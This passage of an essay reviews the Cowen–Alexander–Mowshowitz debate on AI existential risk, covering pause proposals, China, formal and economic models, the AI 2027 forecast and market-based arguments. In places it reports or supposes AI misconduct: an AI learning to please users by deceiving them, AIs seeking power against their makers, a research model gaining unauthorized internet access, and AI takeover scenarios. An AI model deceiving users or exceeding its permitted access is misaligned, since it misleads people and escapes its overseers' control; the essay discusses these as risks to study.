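Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, offered a middle course in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, written in 2023 after he debated Cowen at an Emergent Ventures conference. He compares the dispute to the early arguments over Covid, when one camp wanted endless lockdowns and another wanted to let the virus spread. He thinks the better answer was to make vaccines as fast as possible and wear masks in the meantime. He proposes an "Operation Warp Speed" for alignment, named after the American crash program for Covid vaccines. It would consist of billion-dollar projects that employ the best machine learning researchers, and he thinks private donors could pay for them. Independent auditors would test powerful models before release, and companies would promise not to deploy any model that could cause a catastrophe and failed its safety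 checks.

Aschenbrenner agrees with Cowen about China. He expects AGI to be the most powerful weapon ever made, so he thinks America has to get it first and be able to control it. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over 20 years, which he considers far too high to ignore.

Mowshowitz has little patience for Cowen's fatalism, however. He remembers the German health minister saying in March 2020 that Covid was nothing to worry about, so there was no need to act, and two days later that it was inevitable, so nothing could be done. Aschenbrenner reports Cowen's complaint that Alexander and Mowshowitz had failed to address the China argument. The complaint is unfair to Mowshowitz, who did address the argument, though much more briefly than Aschenbrenner does.

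Aschenbrenner opposed the six-month pause that people were demanding that spring. He argued that companies would use the time to prepare for a bigger training run, and that existing models were not yet dangerous enough to justify a pause. He also thought a deal to stop would be unstable. The Cold War powers could safely cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating and building a few more. But AI gets cheaper to build every year, so if the leaders stopped, somebody else could soon overtake them. He was open to a later pause, when there was evidence of an imminent threat and researchers could make better use of the time.

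His proposal is attractive because it aims to reduce the risk itself. In the last row of the table, alignment research has cut the American risk from 50% to 30%, which makes building first much easier to justify. But the research has to succeed before somebody builds the dangerous system. Researchers also have no equivalent of the 2020 vaccine trials for finding out whether they can control an AI that is smarter than they are.

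### Slowing down in 2026

Mowshowitz never accepted that nobody could affect the pace of AI. He pointed out in 2023 that companies were already slowing some things down over safety concerns, though not always the concerns he cared about.

OpenAI has since stopped some of its most important work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the company had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses show that a leading company can stop even in a race, but they were short and involved only one company. The second lasted eleven days, about a tenth of the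 time it takes for the length of tasks AI can do to double at the pace Kinniment and colleagues measured.

The second pause also shows a weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan. A research model caused the trouble, so a company's promise about what it will release would not have prevented it.

Some of the companies now want to slow down together. Alexander reports that their recent warnings include calls to "pace the frontier," a phrase from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei has wanted something like this since at least 2017, when he worked at OpenAI. That year he said on a podcast that he hoped the organizations building AI could cooperate on safety, and he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company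 would raise more money and win.

Cowen could fairly cite that story as evidence for his side, since one reluctant competitor may be enough to prevent a deal. Still, a slowdown is harder to call unthinkable when the head of a leading AI company is asking for one.

The evidence on China is worse for Mowshowitz. In 2023 he doubted that China could make real progress by itself and thought it might only imitate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimates from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. He estimates that the best downloadable American model is about six months behind. Chinese developers are therefore ahead of American ones in at least downloadable models, which is hard to explain as mere imitation. American companies may have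 stronger models that they haven't released, so Kimi could be further behind the best American models than this estimate suggests.

A developer can follow closely behind a leader without being able to lead, so we cannot infer from the estimate how quickly China would advance if the Americans stopped. But the estimate does suggest that America could lose its lead if it paused for more than a few months and China did not. That makes an agreement more valuable and the "more Chinese" future that Cowen fears more plausible. Such a short lead would also make racing less useful than he hoped, because an American company that reached AGI first might have only a few months to make it safe before a Chinese rival caught up.

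## Cowen's later challenges: publish a model, bet on the market

Cowen answered Alexander almost at once, but he does not appear to have replied directly to Mowshowitz's post. In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), dated 30 March, he called Alexander's account of his argument "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored China, Hayek, Knightian uncertainty, the fact that AI was coming anyway, and the possibility that nobody can make AI much safer until they have seen more of it.

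Some of this is fair, because Alexander was attacking the step from uncertainty to low risk, and most of Cowen's list is about what people should do. But the appeal to Knight doesn't help Cowen, because he still calls extinction a distant possibility. Alexander replied again, as he noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, with a comparison to climate change. He argued that if China won't stop burning coal, that is a serious obstacle to limiting global warming but no reason to give up.

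That April, Cowen also argued that people worried about AI risk had made AI arrive sooner. Two LessWrong writers had said that their own community played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cowen agreed, and called the "Doomsters" the greatest accelerationists of all. He added that talk of existential risk tends to put national security officials in charge of AI, which he doubted the worriers would like. These arguments are awkward for the worriers, but they have no bearing on how large the risk is.

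From then on, Cowen defended his own argument less and increasingly asked people worried about AI risk to back up theirs, first by publishing a formal model and later by betting on the market.

### The demand for a model

In another April post on Marginal Revolution (2023), Cowen published his request to GPT-4 for the leading paper on AGI risk in a refereed science journal. The paper had to contain a formal model or calibration (numbers fitted to the real world) and work toward the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 listed a report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, neither of which fits. Cowen took the answer to be "nothing, there is no such paper". He wrote that he had never seen Alexander or Mowshowitz point to one either, though they would cite a great many sources on other subjects.

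Cowen thought that if the risk were even 30%, somebody should be able to model its basic mechanics. He granted that the lack of a paper did not make the claims wrong. On the podcast EconTalk that spring, he compared AI with Covid and climate change, where people can look at a model, test it against data and decide whether they like it. He said he had asked around and found no such model of how AI ends the world.

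Richard Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, agreed in a comment that the field had neglected formal papers. He knew of one peer-reviewed paper making the case and had another under review. But he did not think a formal model would clarify much. He wanted to show that AI systems might plausibly seek power against their makers' wishes. He thought people who accepted that should want to investigate further, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

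Cowen's demand for a model fits poorly with his radical agnosticism. If nobody can foresee the medium term, a calibrated model of it should not impress anyone. The demand makes more sense as a test of other people's confidence. Someone who announces an 80% chance of doom claims to know a lot, and Cowen can reasonably ask how they reached that number.

He put this to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had written a paper arguing that natural selection favors AIs over humans. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarize the idea: competition among AI systems will give them the drives of evolved creatures, such as self-preservation, dominance and the hoarding of resources. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), Cowen complained that biology and economics are full of models of such processes and that Hendrycks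 had not used one. He suggested two assumptions:

1. People keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so at least for a while AIs will evolve to please people.
2. People can offer AIs something like an employment contract, in which the reward depends on the result. Economists call this a principal-agent model. Even an agent with different goals will often do a fair amount of useful work under a good contract, and people can stop investing in one that shirks.

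He closed by asking whether he could talk Hendrycks down to 79%.

The first assumption is a good one. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point by comparing AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders select for docility. But an AI that pleases people may not be good for them, and it could learn to please its users by deceiving them. The contract works only while humans can check the result and withhold the reward. Cowen concedes this when he says "at least for some while", and Mowshowitz worries about what happens after that.

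### The models people offered

In August 2023, Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander posted *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* on LessWrong, partly in answer to Cowen's EconTalk remarks. They turned an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith into an interactive diagram. Carlsmith had split the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, including whether people can build such systems, whether safe ones are harder to build than unsafe ones, and whether the unsafe ones end up in control. He first estimated the steps at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%, and later raised his total to more than 10%. Readers can enter their own numbers in the diagram and see which steps matter most.

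This was unlikely to satisfy Cowen, whose April post had already linked to Carlsmith's report and two other papers and said they were "not close to counting". His view is understandable, because the report's structure is explicit but its inputs are one careful person's opinions, which no data can test yet. A climate model also contains physics that scientists have checked in other ways.

Economists came closer to what Cowen had in mind. In October 2023, the Marginal Revolution post *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* announced a model. Ely and Szentes (2024), in a paper of the same title, describe profit-seeking firms that use AI to produce things, including more AI. Machines that distort production in favor of machines can then displace machines that produce efficiently for people. How far competition prevents this depends heavily on whether firms can see what their AI is doing.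 A model with ordinary firms and incentives can therefore produce the danger Hendrycks described, though it does not give the probability that this will happen.

In the best-known model, from *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) takes the extinction risk as given, rather than estimating it, and asks how much of it people should accept in return for growth. Jones (2024) published the paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, so it at least meets Cowen's demand for a refereed journal.

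In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* and kills everyone with probability δ each year. Society chooses how many years to run it. When it stops, both the growth and the risk stop. One more year of AI is worth having as long as

*g*/δ > *v*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar does less for them.

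Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Then *g*/δ is 10, so society should run AI until *v* rises from 6 to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption compared with today | Chance of extinction along the way |
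|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

At γ = 1, people accept a one-in-three chance that everybody dies in return for being 55 times richer, but at γ = 2 they stop within five years. Economists commonly use values in this range, so the model does not support a single policy. The risk matters just as much. If δ is 2% a year instead of 1%, *g*/δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not start at all, whatever γ is.

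This is a problem for Cowen's recommendation to take the plunge. In the first row, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% reduces the years of AI from forty to zero, and "a distant possibility" could describe either level of risk.

Jones also finds that the chance that AI might cure diseases is a stronger reason to take risks than money. Suppose people discount the future by 1% a year and face a 1% yearly chance of dying, so that the rest of their life is worth 50 good years (1/0.02) to them now. If AI halves the death rate, that value rises to about 67 (1/0.015). They should accept a one-time risk of death of up to 25% for this gain, even if they care little about getting richer. The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Somebody who cares about future generations as much as Cowen does in *Stubborn Attachments* would accept a far smaller risk, because extinction would also prevent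 all future lives.

Besides running AI or stopping it, people can spend money to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a later paper of his on how much to spend. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also find, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies large spending on safety, and that in some cases people would do better never to build the technology.

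None of these papers derives a high risk from a model, which is what Cowen asked for. Probably no paper can do that convincingly, since nobody has data on AI systems much smarter than humans. But economists can say a lot about what follows from a given level of risk, and most of it favors spending more on safety than anyone does now.

### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone by about 2030. They also published supporting models of computing power and of how quickly AI would improve. Cowen returned to the subject of journals that year, urging the forecasters to submit the work to one, and Mowshowitz pushed back.

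An economics journal often takes more than a year to publish a paper, so referees could still have been reviewing a forecast about 2027 when the events it predicted were due. The forecast also got a fairly tough review outside a journal. In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the timeline model's code and criticized both the shape of its growth curve and how little the result depended on current data. The forecasters accepted some of the criticism and made changes. Referees could have found the same faults, and a journal's approval would have carried more weight with people who do not read LessWrong, which was part of Cowen's point in 2023.

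*AI 2027* is also the kind of detailed story that Cowen's essay warns about. The whole sequence is very unlikely to happen as written, and its writers would agree. They meant it to show how one step might lead to the next.

### Shorting the apocalypse

Cowen also challenges people who worry about AI to say whether they are "short the market", meaning that they have borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. In Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he lists ten answers he has heard from effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible and often worry about AI. Some answer that they don't know when the world will end, others that they have no need for money. He says all ten answers go wrong at the first step, leaves readers to work out why, and suggests they ask an AI model for help.

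A short cannot pay off after human extinction, because nobody is left to pay or collect the winnings. If AI makes companies hugely profitable until it kills everyone, the short seller loses money until then. The bet pays off only if prices fall while people still have time to use the money.

Cowen advises keeping most of your savings invested and spending a little each year on put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. Puts gain value when the market falls, and the buyer can lose only the price paid for them. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), posted in August, he quotes the science writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to enrich the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers says shorting would be terrible in the first case and pointless in the second. Cowen replies that most of the bad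 scenarios pass through a stage of great alarm in which the puts would pay off. He suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and treating it as insurance.

This advice is better than Chivers allows, but its value depends on the odds. Somebody who shares Alexander's 33% estimate and spreads it over 30 years expects about a 1.3% chance of disaster each year. If half of those disasters come with a visible crash first, the chance of collecting is about 0.7% a year, so the puts would have to pay roughly 150 times their cost to break even on AI alone. They also pay in ordinary crashes, but their sellers charge for that. Somebody who expects a sudden end has no reason to buy them.

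In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen challenges the claim that the end would come too suddenly for markets to fall first. If prices never fall in advance, he says, then the next twenty years of evidence will not persuade even a few more investors, and he asks why anyone should be persuaded now. This is a fair point against people who say no warning is possible. But investors could come to believe in a 10% risk of extinction and still hold shares, because no other investment would pay out after extinction either.

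Cowen also infers that the worriers don't believe what they say, because they aren't buying puts. This is weak evidence, since people often fail to buy sensible insurance. Some worriers have made costlier choices than buying options. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though he expected the refusal to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take back his shares.

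### The interest-rate version

A stronger form of the market argument uses interest rates instead of share prices. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set it out in January 2023, before Cowen wrote his essay. In the standard model of saving, the interest rate after inflation is

*r* = ρ + δ + γ*g*

Here ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is growth in consumption, and γ is the same measure of how fast extra consumption loses its value. People have less reason to save if they might not be alive in twenty years, or if they expect to be much richer by then and so need the money less. In both cases they save less and borrow more, so lenders can charge higher interest.

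If ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and growth is 2%, *r* is 3% with no extinction risk. An extinction risk of 2% a year, or about 33% over twenty years, raises *r* to 5%. If instead AI is safe and raises growth to 10%, *r* is 11%. For most of 2025, inflation-protected ten-year US government bonds paid about 2%. By this measure, investors expected neither a disaster nor extremely rapid growth.

The same example partly supports Cowen on shares. A share whose dividends grow at the rate *g* is worth its dividend divided by *r* − *g*. With no extinction risk, this is 1/0.01, or 100 times the dividend. With the 2% risk, it is 1/0.03, or about 33 times. Shares would therefore lose two thirds of their value once investors believed in the risk, long before anybody died, unless AI also raised profits a great deal. Cowen says in the addendum to his 2024 post that prices fall when people recognize that doom might be coming.

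The political writer Matthew Yglesias thinks AI would raise profits. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, published on 10 September, Yglesias (2026) replied to Cowen that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI is mostly bullish. They told him to buy Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and he did well out of it. He says they believe that AI will become transformative and that this might kill everyone. The second claim is the basis for their politics, but the first matters more to an investor. He says the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble, and admits it is a little embarrassing that they sound so much like the optimists.

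Cowen's answer to the Nvidia point, written in August, is that a long position reveals little about its owner's beliefs, because it can earn an ordinary return even if the owner is wrong about everything. That is true of an index fund but less true of a large early bet on Nvidia, which paid off because AI grew much faster than most investors expected. Even so, the bet tested only the first of Yglesias's two claims.

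Six days after Yglesias's column, Cowen (2026), in *Wednesday assorted links*, linked to an X user's reply to Yglesias. The user argued that if the future holds either ruin or a boom, bond rates should "go to the moon", because nobody would lend at 5% when they will either never be repaid or would have earned more from soaring stocks. This argument restates the formula in words, with δ and *g* both high, and it is the best version of Cowen's challenge. Yglesias can explain why worriers own shares, but his explanation implies that they should expect much higher interest rates.

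Low interest rates also count against anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon, whether they think it will end well or badly. Someone worried about AI who accepts this argument can sensibly borrow at a low fixed rate or bet against long-term bonds, and both trades can pay off before any catastrophe.

How much to defer to bond prices is a separate question. Chow and colleagues called it reasonable to trust them, and said in early 2023 that traders were decisively rejecting the arrival of transformative AI within ten years. Nearly four years later, the shortest forecasts of its arrival look much less eccentric. Bond traders are very good at estimating inflation over the next few years, but they have never had to price the end of the world and would not get rich by pricing it correctly.

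### Cowen's own forecast

Cowen made predictions of his own while asking others for models and bets. In February 2024, Mowshowitz wrote a long commentary on Cowen's appearance on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. As Mowshowitz understood him, Cowen now expected greater intelligence to change rather little. Cowen has since estimated that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make people about 16% richer after thirty years than they would be without it. In April 2025 he said that OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI, and that the world would take a long time to use it properly.

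His reason is bottlenecks. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, he says that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind". If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test on patients, it would still take eight years even if an AI designed it instantly.

Cowen may well be right about growth, but half a percentage point a year is a fairly precise medium-term prediction. That is hard to reconcile with his 2023 essay, which ruled out predictions beyond the short term. He could defend it as a broad forecast that rests on general economics and needs no detailed story. But Mowshowitz says his own forecast also rests on broad reasoning and needs no detailed story, so Cowen needs a reason to accept one and reject the other.

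Bottlenecks are also a weaker argument against extinction risk than against rapid growth. Growth needs many parts of the economy to work at once, so the weakest part holds it back, but a disaster may need only one thing to go wrong. Cowen himself said in 2023 that destroying is easier than creating.

In March 2026 Cowen published a short book online, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*. The title refers to the 19th-century change in economics that he and Tabarrok named their blog after. In the last chapter he considers why that way of thinking will dwindle and what will replace it. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) reads it as a lament that economists' intuitions no longer work. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Tyler Cowen on the state of economics and AI*, quotes Cowen's claim that empirical economics is cutting its ties to intuitive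 theory, and says he kept wondering what Cowen's model of AI was. Cowen had been asking people worried about AI much the same question for three years. If economists now get good results without a theory they can explain, it is also harder to insist that a warning about AI must include such a theory.

By the summer of 2026, Cowen had moved closer to the conclusion that Alexander accused him of in 2023. At the end of his August post, he suggests that the worriers don't buy puts because they sense, deep down, that AI will have significant costs but "really won't be that bad after all". He calls these "words to live by". He now bases this view on the market and the worriers' own behavior rather than on how little we know.
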